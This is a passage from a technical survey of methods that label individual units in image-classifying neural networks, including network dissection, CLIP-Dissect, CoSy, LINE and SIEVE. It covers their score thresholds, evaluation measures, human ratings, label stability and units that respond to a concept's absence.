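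A further experiment shows that a label reveals little about why a unit responds. Khosla and Wehbe trained the same model again without any photographs of people. "Head" was still the best match for 1,935 units, compared with 2,192 before, although the median IoU fell from about 0.13 to 0.08. Since the new training images contained no human heads, these units must respond to more general patterns that heads share, perhaps certain arrangements of round shapes. Khosla and Wehbe think the same is true of the brain region itself.

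Khosla and Wehbe also drew conclusions from labels that did not appear. In a model of the whole ventral visual cortex, with 28,910 voxels, most of the matching units detected heads, signboards, skin or food. No unit matched cars, doors, chairs or most other concepts on the list, and they take this as evidence that no part of this area specialises in them. The argument is reasonable for things that are large and common in the photographs, such as cars. It is weaker for small or rare things, which can hardly reach the detector cutoff, and it cannot rule out specialisation in concepts that are not on the list.

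### Confirming labels with pictures from the web

Checking each label on pictures from another source can reduce the influence of the probe images. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, did this for a network that distinguishes ten kinds of scene. They studied a late layer of 64 units, each of which produces a single number per image instead of an activation map. For each unit, they collected one group of images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and another that activated it to at most 20%. A concept induction program then searched a hierarchy of concepts derived from Wikipedia for a description that fits the first group and not the second. The program scores each description by its coverage, the share of images in the two groups that the description sorts correctly.

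To test each label, Sen Sarma and colleagues searched Google Images for it and ran the pictures through the network. They counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures activated the unit. They confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 units using images from the SUN2012 dataset. An earlier study had confirmed 19 using the same procedure with ADE20K.

The 13 additional units found with SUN2012 could come from the dataset, the network or both, so they don't show that SUN2012 is the better probe dataset. Each study used whichever network classified its scenes best, which was a ResNet50V2 for ADE20K and an InceptionV3 for SUN2012. To separate the two effects, someone would have to label one network with both datasets, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did.

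A unit that is active on almost everything can also pass the 80% rule fairly easily. The unit labelled "cars" passed it, but its average activation was 1.66 for pictures of cars and 1.59 for pictures of other things. The unit labelled "crosswalk" is far more selective, with averages of 3.20 and 0.29. Sen Sarma and colleagues caught such cases with a statistical test on pictures they had set aside. Of the 32 units, 29 passed this test.

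### Free words instead of a fixed list

Network dissection has a short list of concepts because each one needs masks, and masks are expensive. CLIP-Dissect, the method of Oikarinen and Weng, avoids masks by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors, and an image and a text that fits it get similar vectors. CLIP-Dissect therefore needs only unlabelled images and a list of words, and the two can come from different sources. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words.

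The procedure starts by having CLIP score every image against every word. The researchers then run the same images through the network they want to study and record each unit's average activation for each image. Finally, they look for the word whose scores best fit the unit's activations. Of the four measures of fit that they tried, this one worked best:

fit(t, k) = log E[p(t | B_k)] − λ log p(t)

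B_k is the set of images that show what unit k responds to. Its exact membership is uncertain, so the formula averages (E) over the possibilities, in practice considering only the 100 images that activate the unit most strongly. The first term is high if the word t fits all of these images according to CLIP. The second term subtracts how well the word fits the images that most strongly activate the layer's units in general, so that a vague word such as "picture" isn't chosen for every unit. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty.

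Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, where the correct names are known. They scored each label by how close its meaning was to the correct name, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Method | Images | Words | Similarity to the correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | Broden | Broden | 0.30 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | Broden | 0.42 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
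| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | ImageNet category names | 0.97 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 20,000 common words | 0.39 |
| CLIP-Dissect | CIFAR-100 | 20,000 common words | 0.37 |

The list of words and the choice of images still matter a great deal. Using the same network and the category names as the list each time, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 95.0% of the units with ImageNet photographs, 70.5% with Broden's images, and 46.2% with CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures. Researchers still have to choose suitable images, though this is much easier when the images don't need masks.

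CLIP-Dissect also did better than network dissection when both used Broden's images and words. For the 267 scenes whose names are in Broden, it found the exact name in 58.1% of cases, compared with 43.8% for network dissection, and it did so without using Broden's labels. It is also much faster, taking under four minutes for five layers of a ResNet-50, while network dissection takes more than four hours.

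CLIP-Dissect can also name concepts that appear in none of the images. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet CLIP-Dissect used it to identify the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified a unit for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Presumably the unit and CLIP both respond a little more strongly to pictures that look slightly like a heron. Network dissection cannot do this, because a concept missing from the images always has an IoU of zero.

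However, CLIP-Dissect averages over the whole activation map, so it ignores where a unit is active. If lamps usually stand on tables, it can't directly tell whether a unit responds to the lamp or the table. Oikarinen and Weng report that it has some difficulty with low-level concepts and sometimes gives units names that are too elaborate. It also depends on what CLIP has learned, and they warn that it may not work for specialised material such as astronomical images. In their evaluation of 500 randomly chosen units, 65.5% of the descriptions were judged a good match.

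MILAN, another method from 2022, has no word list. People describe in their own words what the images that most strongly activate a unit have in common, and a captioning model learns from many such descriptions to write them for new units. How well it works depends on the units it was trained on. Oikarinen and Weng found that a version trained only on units from scene networks struggled to describe the spider units of an ImageNet classifier. They also found that MILAN's descriptions were often too general, such as "vehicles" for a unit that responds to buses.

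### Testing a label with generated pictures

Free labels are hard to check because there are no masks to compare them with. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses generated images instead. If a method names a unit "submarine", a text-to-image model produces a set of submarine pictures, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on these with its activations on ordinary photographs. Their main score, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It is 1 for a perfect label and about 0.5 for a useless one.

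Kopf and colleagues first checked the test on output units. The correct names scored 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, and random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. They then tested labels for 50 late-layer units in each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged between 0.78 and 0.95, depending on the network, while MILAN's averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, which is close to guessing. MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the generator, because labels such as "white areas" and "similar patterns" are hard to draw. Scores were also lower in early layers, where units tend to respond to colours and textures.

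CoSy tests only whether pictures of the label activate the unit. If a unit responds equally to all dogs and a method names it "poodle", generated poodles will activate it strongly, and the label will score almost perfectly even though it is far too narrow. IoU would reveal the mistake, because the unit's activity on every other breed would lower the label's score.

Two methods from 2026 build this kind of test into the labelling. The first, *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to improve labels step by step. It starts with ten of ImageNet's category names, five that fit the unit best and five chosen at random. The language model proposes a new name based on these names and their scores, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on the pictures becomes the new name's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes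 a summary of the three best names, and the name with the highest score becomes the label. One unit's labels began as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended as "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the final labels were not in the starting vocabulary, which gives some idea of how often even a list of 1,000 categories lacks the best available word.

LINE's labels average 0.95 on CoSy, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. However, LINE and CoSy use the same image generator, so LINE can pick labels that happen to suit that generator's style. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. They also tested the labels on real photographs, correlating each unit's activation with another image-text model's score for how well the label fits each photograph. LINE had the highest correlation overall, but it was only about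 0.05. Even good labels seem to describe a unit's strongest responses but explain very little of its activity across ordinary images.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents the second method, SIEVE, which is designed to discard doubtful labels. SIEVE first keeps only units with a clear preference, meaning that the 99th percentile of a unit's activations is more than ten times the median. It then groups the images that activate the unit most strongly and names each group separately, so a polysemantic unit can have several labels. The names still come from a fixed list, either Broden's or 3,000 common words. An image generator then makes pictures from each name, and SIEVE keeps the name only if enough of them push the unit into the top 1% of its usual range.

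In a ResNet-50, 86.3% of the pictures for SIEVE's labels did so, against 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect and 45.0% for network dissection. This comparison favors SIEVE, because SIEVE removes the labels that fail this test and is then scored on the rest. Without that step, its figure was 72.9%. On output units, where the correct label is known, SIEVE's labels were barely closer to it than CLIP-Dissect's, with similarities of 0.455 and 0.446.

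Both methods depend on a generator that can produce realistic images of the subject. For a network trained on satellite images, SIEVE's figure fell to 75.5% and CLIP-Dissect's to 43.2%, because the generated pictures did not look much like real aerial views. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect similar trouble with medical images. So free words are least reliable in fields where ready-made masks are also hardest to find.

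### Practical rules

Probe images should resemble the network's training data. Ramaswamy and colleagues measure the resemblance by resetting the network's final layer, retraining it on the probe images to reproduce the network's original predictions, and checking how often it succeeds. For their scene classifier, the retrained layer matched the original predictions 75.7% of the time with ADE20K but only 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20K was the better choice, though far from ideal. For a bird classifier, the figure was 89.3% with test images from the same collection as its training images.

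Before labelling any units, researchers should count how many images and pixels each concept has. They should then remove concepts that are too rare to reach the detector cutoff, or find more pictures of them. If the images come from several sources, researchers should make sure that the sources use the same word for the same thing.

It helps to label the units with at least two datasets, because a name is more trustworthy if more than one dataset produces it. When the datasets give a unit different names, researchers can report each name with its score and check the unit's strongest images for something the named concepts have in common. A unit that matches nothing is better described as "no match on this list" than as uninterpretable. Its strongest images may well suggest a concept to add.

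Labels written in free words are best tested with a different helper model from the one that produced them, on a set of images that includes real photographs. For medical scans or satellite images, even a few hundred images labelled by a specialist are probably a better check than any number of generated ones.

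## Choosing the threshold and the score

Network dissection sets each unit's activation threshold so that the unit is active at 0.5% of positions, and counts the unit as a detector for a concept only if their IoU exceeds 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 cutoff as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 0.3. These scores are low partly because the activation threshold makes a high IoU mathematically impossible for most concepts.

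### The ceiling on IoU

Suppose a unit is active on a share q of the pixels and a concept covers a share p of the same pixels. Their overlap cannot exceed the smaller area, and their union cannot be smaller than the larger one. So

IoU ≤ min(p, q) / max(p, q)

A score of 1 is possible only if p equals q. The score can exceed a cutoff c only if the concept covers more than c·q and less than q/c of the pixels. With q = 0.005 and c = 0.04, that means between 0.02% and 12.5%. No unit can exceed the cutoff for a concept outside this range, however well it detects that concept.

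| Share of pixels covered by the concept | Highest possible IoU, q = 0.5% | Highest possible IoU, q = 1% | Share of the unit's activity on the concept at IoU 0.04, q = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 100% |
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |

The last column shows that the share of a unit's activity that must fall on a concept to reach an IoU of 0.04 depends on how many pixels the concept covers. If the concept covers 0.5% of the pixels, a unit passes with about 8% of its activity on the concept. If it covers 12.5%, a unit only just passes even with all of its activity there. A score of 0.2 is therefore mediocre for a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels, but close to the maximum for one that covers 2%.

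The upper limit affects colours most. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers about 9% of the pixels on average, and at that coverage the highest possible score is 0.055. If grey covers more than an eighth of all pixels, no unit can count as a grey detector.

The lower limit excludes rare objects. Broden's object labels come from ADE and Pascal, which have about 30,000 images between them. An object that appears in only ten images, the minimum for inclusion, would have to fill about 60% of each to reach 0.02% of the pixels. An object that appears in 491 images, the average, would have to fill 1.2% of each.

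These limits assume that a unit is equally active across Broden's sources. Each IoU covers only the images labelled for the concept's category, so for an exact ceiling, q must be the unit's active share of the pixels in those images. For example, each of the 47 textures covers about 2% of the texture images. A unit active on 0.5% of the pixels in those images can score at most about 0.24, but a unit that is active mostly in texture images could be active on 2% of their pixels, which would raise its ceiling to nearly 1.

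The 2020 version of the method uses q = 0.01 with the same cutoff, which moves the range to between 0.04% and 25%. This favors large things such as walls and sky but excludes more of the rare concepts. The caveat about subsets does not apply to that version because it has masks for every image.

### Does the cutoff change the ranking?

Bau and colleagues stated in 2017 that the cutoff does not affect the ranking of networks, and Zhou and colleagues repeated the claim in the longer version of the work. Neither group showed data for it. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021), which dissects networks that diagnose chest X-rays, relies on the same idea and keeps the cutoff at 0.04 on the grounds that only the comparison between models matters.

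*Concept-Monitor* (2023) provides some indirect support. It varied the cutoff for CLIP-Dissect's score and found that later layers had more interpretable units at every setting, until the cutoff was so high that no unit passed. But the score was different, and the comparison was between layers.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs?*, list the units that network dissection labelled as bus detectors in one layer of each of three networks, with their IoU to two decimal places. Counting these units at different cutoffs is a small, direct test of how the threshold affects the number of detectors, and gives the following numbers.

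| Minimum IoU | VGG-16, trained on scenes | GoogLeNet, trained on scenes | GoogLeNet, trained on objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7 | 17 | 25 |
| 0.06 | 5 | 13 | 17 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The ranking reverses completely. The GoogLeNet trained on objects has the most bus detectors at 0.04 and none at 0.15. A network with many weak detectors can thus rank above one with a few strong detectors at a low cutoff and below it at a higher one, so researchers who compare networks should report the counts at several cutoffs. This is only one concept, and totals over all of Broden may well be steadier, so the reversal does not refute the 2017 statement.

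### What a looser activation threshold finds

The activation threshold affects which labels units receive. Zhou and colleagues varied the share of activations counted as active from 0.25% to 4% in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet. Below 0.5% they found fewer objects, and above it more units matched colours, textures and large regions. Two units that matched paintings and horses at 0.5% both became detectors of the colour brown at higher shares.

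The ceiling on the score predicts some of this. When the active share rises from 0.5% to 4%, the ceiling rises from about 0.055 to 0.44 for a colour that covers 9% of the pixels, and falls from 1 to 0.125 for an object that covers 0.5%.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports a similar shift in 100 randomly chosen units, but argues that mask size cannot fully explain it. The best evidence is that high and low activation ranges produce different mixtures of labels even when both contain the same share of activations. Units apparently respond to different concepts at different strengths, so later methods label the lower ranges separately.

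There are good arguments for a tight threshold, since the strongest activations seem to be the most reliable sign of a concept. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) studies transformers, networks that process an image or text as a series of small pieces, and measures how well the strongest activations for a concept reveal whether it is present. Detection generally worked best with only the top 5–10% of the activations found where the concept was present, and became much worse as the threshold loosened.

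But the 100 images that activate a unit most, or 0.2% of the images used, contribute only about 1.5% of its total effect, according to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024). A label can therefore describe a unit's strongest responses correctly and still leave nearly all of its effect unexplained.

### Does any unit deserve the name "object detector"?

Gale and colleagues applied several measures of selectivity to the same 5,210 units in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the 721,536 training images that the network had classified correctly. The units came from the last convolutional layer and two fully connected layers, where each unit produces a single number per image. The table shows the results for one unit, in the first fully connected layer, that seems to detect monarch butterflies.

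| Measure | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of the 60 most activating images that belong to the class | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) | (μ_A − μ_B) / (μ_A + μ_B), where μ_A is the mean activation for the class and μ_B the mean for all other images | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | share of the class above a threshold, minus the share of other images above it, at the best threshold | 0.82 |
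| Recall at the top-60 threshold | share of the class among the 60 most activating images | 0.05 |

The unit is clearly a butterfly detector by the 75% criterion that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used in 2014, since 59 of its top 60 images show monarchs. But the dataset has 1,241 monarch images, so a threshold at the top 60 misses 95% of them, and 72 of the monarch images do not activate the unit at all. The threshold with the highest informedness includes most of the butterflies, but over 99% of the images above it show something else.

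This last figure sounds worse than it is, because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images. If a unit responded to 90% of them and to just 5% of the other images, 97% of its responses would still be to images without monarchs. The low recall is a more serious problem, because recall doesn't depend on how rare monarchs are.

No unit met the strictest measure, which requires every image of a class to activate the unit more than any image from outside the class does. Gale and colleagues also calculated what share of a class's images activate a unit more than any outside image does. The highest share in the network was 8%, again for monarchs.

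CCMAS can be particularly misleading. In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units scored above 0.9 for CCMAS, while 14 did for precision. A unit that responds only to a single butterfly picture gets a perfect CCMAS because its mean activation for all other images is zero. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, so its high maypole score is weak evidence that it is specific to maypoles.

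The results differed again when Gale and colleagues generated images that strongly activate each unit and asked volunteers whether they saw a common object, animal or place in them. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for only 4.3% of the units in the last convolutional layer, compared with 59.3% of the output units.

They then tested the bus detectors from the three networks on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which were labelled as buses. The unit with the highest IoU overall, 0.17, had 27 buses among its 100 most activating images. In the GoogLeNet trained on objects, the unit with the highest IoU, 0.11, had none, while another with an IoU of 0.08 had 58, the most of any bus detector but still below 75%.

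Some of the false alarms may be mistakes in the test. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a street scene labelled "traffic light" counts as an error even if it contains a bus. IoU also measures location, which this test ignores. But neither fact explains how a bus detector can have no bus photographs among its top 100. Perhaps it responds to something, such as rows of windows, that buses in Broden share with other things.

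Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, though they acknowledge that this partly depends on the definition. One standard they consider reasonable is that a detector should have some threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms. The butterfly unit fails this standard because its hits outnumber its false alarms only at thresholds where it misses most butterflies. An IoU above 0.04 is a much weaker requirement, but readers will easily take the label "bus detector" to mean more than that.

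### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

One way to choose between the many measures is to test them, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) do in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They start with a unit that responds to pets, and with six images that show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for the first three.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
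| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Here the label is a prediction of when the unit is active. Recall is the share of active images that contain the concept, and precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the unit. Gale and colleagues instead treat the unit as a predictor of the concept, so their precision is recall in this table. If the right label is "pet", the broader label "animal" has the same recall and the narrower label "dog" has the same precision, but "pet" has the highest IoU.

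Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for any measure. The missing-labels test takes the correct concept and deletes half of its labels at random, as if the concept were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds false labels to random images until the concept has twice as many labels, as if it were too broad. A good measure should give the altered concept a lower score. They ran both tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a measure's score had to fall by more than 0.001 of its range for over 90% of the units in every test.

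| Measure | What it compares | Units with a lower score, missing labels | Units with a lower score, extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of active images with the concept | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | share of images with the concept that are active | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | share of images where unit and concept agree | 24% | 70% |
| AUC | chance that an active image has a higher concept value than an inactive one | 95% | 59% |
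| Inverse AUC | chance that an image with the concept activates the unit more than one without | 53% | 100% |
| Mean activation difference | mean activation with the concept minus the mean without it | 60% | 99% |
| IoU | overlap divided by union | 94% | 100% |
| F1 | twice the overlap divided by the sum of both sets | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | how closely activations and labels vary together | 99% | 100% |
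| Cosine similarity | angle between the lists of activations and labels | 99% | 99% |
| AUPRC | precision averaged over all levels of recall | 96% | 99% |

The percentages are for real units. Of the 18 measures tested, only the last five in the table passed. Eleven failed, and two, including the measure behind CLIP-Dissect, gave unclear results. IoU and F1 always rank labels in the same order, because F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU).

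Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in one image out of 1,000 and a unit detects it perfectly. If we add as many false labels as there are true ones, IoU drops from 1 to 0.5, but AUC falls only to 0.9995 because the false labels affect just 0.1% of the inactive images. Deleting half of the labels hardly changes the mean activation difference, because the remaining labelled images still activate the unit and the others are too few to shift the average of the much larger group of inactive images they join.

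Tests with generated pictures, such as CoSy, give high scores to names that are too narrow because they use inverse AUC or the mean activation difference. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that these measures have one advantage in such tests. Some of the ordinary photographs used for comparison will contain the concept without being labelled for it, and missing labels barely affect either measure. They recommend combining these measures with one that penalizes names that are too narrow.

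Passing both tests is necessary for a good measure but not sufficient. In a further test on units whose concepts are known, such as output units, Oikarinen and colleagues checked how reliably each measure scores correct labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU and F1 0.81, and recall 0.67. IoU probably loses some accuracy because it reduces each activation to active or inactive, and no single threshold suits every unit. Correlation avoids this by using the activations a_i and labels c_i of all n images directly:

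ρ = (1/n) Σᵢ (a_i − μ_a)(c_i − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

Here μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the means, so adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes it.

These results also overstate how well IoU works in network dissection, because the researchers tuned the activation threshold for each setting, while network dissection keeps it fixed. With a fixed threshold, IoU can be highest for a label that is too narrow. Suppose a unit responds to all trees, which cover 2% of the pixels, but the threshold keeps only the 0.5% of pixels where the unit responds most strongly. The score for "tree" is then 0.25. If palms cover 0.5% of the pixels and half of the kept pixels fall on them, "palm" scores 0.33 and becomes the label.

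### Asking people about more than the strongest images

In the 2017 ratings of network dissection's labels, as in many human tests since, people saw only the images that activate a unit most. When they judge whether a label fits these images, they are estimating recall, the share of active images that contain the concept. They would accept "animal" for the pets unit, because they never see the bears and monkeys that leave it inactive.

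Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had people judge images from a unit's whole range of activations so that they could calculate correlation. Having people judge every image for one unit and one label would have cost about $600, so the researchers used SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to choose the images most likely to affect the result. They corrected for this selection when calculating the correlation. This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 30.

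Raters were also careless, and about 13% of their answers were wrong. If a concept appears in one image out of 1,000, that error rate produces about 150 false positives for each true one. The researchers therefore combined the ratings with SigLIP's estimate of how likely the concept was to be present, which cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of five. For each pair of unit and label, two people rated 90 images, at a cost of 72 cents.

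The study compared five labelling methods on 100 units from each of two ImageNet classifiers. Linear explanations, which are fitted to all of a unit's activations, had the highest average correlation at 0.19. CLIP-Dissect followed with 0.16, and the other three, two of which use large language models, had about 0.12. Even the best labels therefore predict only a small part of a unit's behaviour. SigLIP contributed to the combined ratings, and linear explanations also rely on it, which could have given them an advantage. However, they still came first when the researchers left SigLIP out of the ratings.

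Oikarinen and colleagues left network dissection out of their human study after it scored low in an automated test. It scored 0.12 on a ResNet-50, compared with 0.24 for linear explanations, and 0.03 on a vision transformer. They attribute the low scores mainly to the Broden dataset, which lacks the animal species needed to describe units in the late layers of ImageNet classifiers. They think the method might do better on scene classifiers or earlier layers. The transformer result is also somewhat unfair because the transformer's units had no activation maps, so the researchers had to fill each map with a single repeated value.

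### How much data a label needs

Even a good measure can give the wrong label if the probe dataset is too small. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a score may be from the value it would have with unlimited data. For IoU, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error for every concept on a list of size C is at most

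√( log(2C/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of samples in which the unit is active or the concept is present. Samples with neither do not help. For Broden's 1,197 concepts and a 95% guarantee, keeping the error below 0.04 takes about 3,400 such samples, and keeping it below 0.01 takes about 54,000. The samples have to be independent, so the many pixels of one photograph cannot count separately. The formula covers the worst case and real errors are usually smaller, but it suggests caution about any label that only just passes the cutoff.

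In simulations with a concept present in 0.1% of samples, IoU needed far fewer samples than AUC to reach the same error. Accuracy needed the fewest, but it fails the tests for both narrow and broad labels.

Yan and colleagues also propose a way to check a unit's label. They draw 100 new datasets from the probe dataset by picking images at random with replacement, use each one to label the unit, and count how often each label appears.

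| Network | Network dissection: runs with the most common label | CLIP-Dissect: runs with the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% |

For the ConvNeXt, it took an average of seven different labels to cover 90% of network dissection's runs, and a single run would show only one of them.

Instead of a single label, researchers can report the smallest set of labels that covers, for example, 95 of the 100 runs. If the correct concept were missing from this set, at least 95 runs would have produced a wrong label, which is unlikely if each run is usually right. Yan and colleagues use this reasoning to guarantee a minimum probability that the set contains the correct concept. They assume that the concept is on the list and that its true score is clearly higher than any other, but both assumptions are often in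 doubt. All the runs also use the same images, so they can produce the same label even if another dataset would give a different one. The unit that Ramaswamy and colleagues found to match pool tables in one dataset and horses in another might well look stable in both.

### Units that respond to what is missing

All these scores match a unit to concepts whose presence activates it. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies units that encode the absence of a concept, meaning that adding the concept to an image lowers their activation. Such a unit needs a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept, and some other input that activates it when the concept is missing. For example, features of border collies activate one unit in a ResNet-50, and features of Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppress it, which presumably helps the network tell the two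 breeds apart.

To measure the effect, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each unit in a network's last layer before the classifier. They pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image and recorded the average activation.

| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| One that activates the unit most | 3.88 | 0.25 |
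| One that activates the unit least | 0.94 | 0.03 |

A random patch lowered the activation by about 10%, while the least activating patches lowered it by 68% in the VGG19 and 83% in the ResNet-50. These patches cover only about 5% of a standard image, so they must be suppressing the unit's response to the rest of the image. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer.

Network dissection cannot detect that a concept suppresses a unit. If Leonbergers suppress a unit, its IoU for them is zero, the same as for any concept that has no effect on it. Logical formulas containing NOT, a later extension of the method, do not solve this either. "NOT Leonberger" means only that the unit's active regions do not overlap with Leonbergers in the probe images. When Hesse and colleagues inserted patches of the concepts that such formulas exclude, the activation fell no further than with random patches.

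Overlooking absences can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign example had a coloured patch next to it. A standard correction discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. When they added patches to malignant examples instead, the network classified only 17% of them correctly, because it had also learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. Correcting for both the presence and the absence of the patch raised this to 43%.

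To find concepts that suppress a unit, researchers look for the images that give the unit its lowest values, measured before the layer replaces negative values with zero. Network dissection could compare the lowest 0.5% of these values with the labelled masks. A match would show only that the unit's values are low where the concept appears, so researchers would still have to insert the concept into other images to confirm that it suppresses the unit.

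## Counting concept detectors and comparing networks

Once the units in a layer have labels, researchers can summarise the layer in one number and compare it with other layers and networks. They can count detector units, which are the units that exceed the cutoff of 0.04 for some concept, or unique detectors, which are the different concepts that these units match. Six grass units count as six detector units but only one unique detector.

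A layer can have many more detector units than distinct concepts they detect. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, 81 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer detect objects, but they cover only 40 different objects, according to slides by Bau and colleagues. The gap can be even larger early in training. After 1,108 training steps, the fourth layer of a scene-classifying AlexNet had 166 detector units for 20 concepts, according to MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. At least 19 of those units detected grass. Counting detector units would rank this layer above the last layer of the same network after more than a million steps, which has 102.

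Bau and colleagues therefore compare networks by unique detectors, which a layer can only increase by matching more concepts. A layer can't have more unique detectors than units, so wide layers have an advantage, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the measure may favour large networks. They also report the number of unique detectors divided by the number of units. This ratio tends to put wide layers at a disadvantage, because the more units a layer has, the more likely a new one is to repeat a concept.

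### From colours to objects

Early layers mostly contain colour and texture units, and late layers mostly object units. The table shows this for the units that people could describe in an AlexNet trained on scenes.

| Type of unit | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
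| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Colours and textures account for 96% of these units in conv1 but 18% in conv5, where 59% are object units. The labels from network dissection follow the same pattern. We should expect this from the architecture, because a unit in the first layer depends on a patch of the image too small to contain a bed. The result therefore supports the method more than it shows anything surprising about the network.

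In 2020, Bau and colleagues counted the concepts in a VGG-16 that classifies scenes. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, match 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, conv5_1 matches only 28 object classes, but 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. These counts are consistent with the network assembling parts into objects between the two layers, but they don't show which units feed into which. They also can't be compared with the counts from 2017, because the thresholds and the list of concepts had changed.

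Unit 150 in conv5_3, the airplane unit that Bau and colleagues tested on ImageNet, learned to detect airplanes without any airplane labels. The network was trained to classify scenes, and five of its 365 categories have to do with aviation: airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. Photographs in these categories don't always show an airplane, but the unit still matches airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, presumably because they help the network tell a runway from a highway.

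The unit's balanced accuracy of 85.6% in that test weights airplane photographs and all others equally, although only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the unit is equally accurate on both groups, about 14% of the other photographs activate it above the test's threshold of 23.4. In an ordinary sample of ImageNet, only about one in 85 of the photographs above the threshold would then show an airplane. The unit provides good evidence about airplanes but would be a poor airplane detector by itself.

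### Depth, width and architecture

Bau and colleagues found that ResNet-152 had the largest number of unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later added DenseNet-161, which ranked second. Both groups suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable.

Depth does not fully explain the order, however. VGG-16 ranks above GoogLeNet, though it has 16 layers to GoogLeNet's 22, and DenseNet-161 ranks below the slightly shallower ResNet-152. Width does not fully explain the order either. The last convolutional layer has 256 units in AlexNet, 512 in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-152, which fits the ranking, but GoogLeNet's has 1,024 and still has fewer unique detectors than VGG-16's. VGG-16 has the most unique detectors per unit. The five designs differ in too many ways to tell from the ranking which difference matters.

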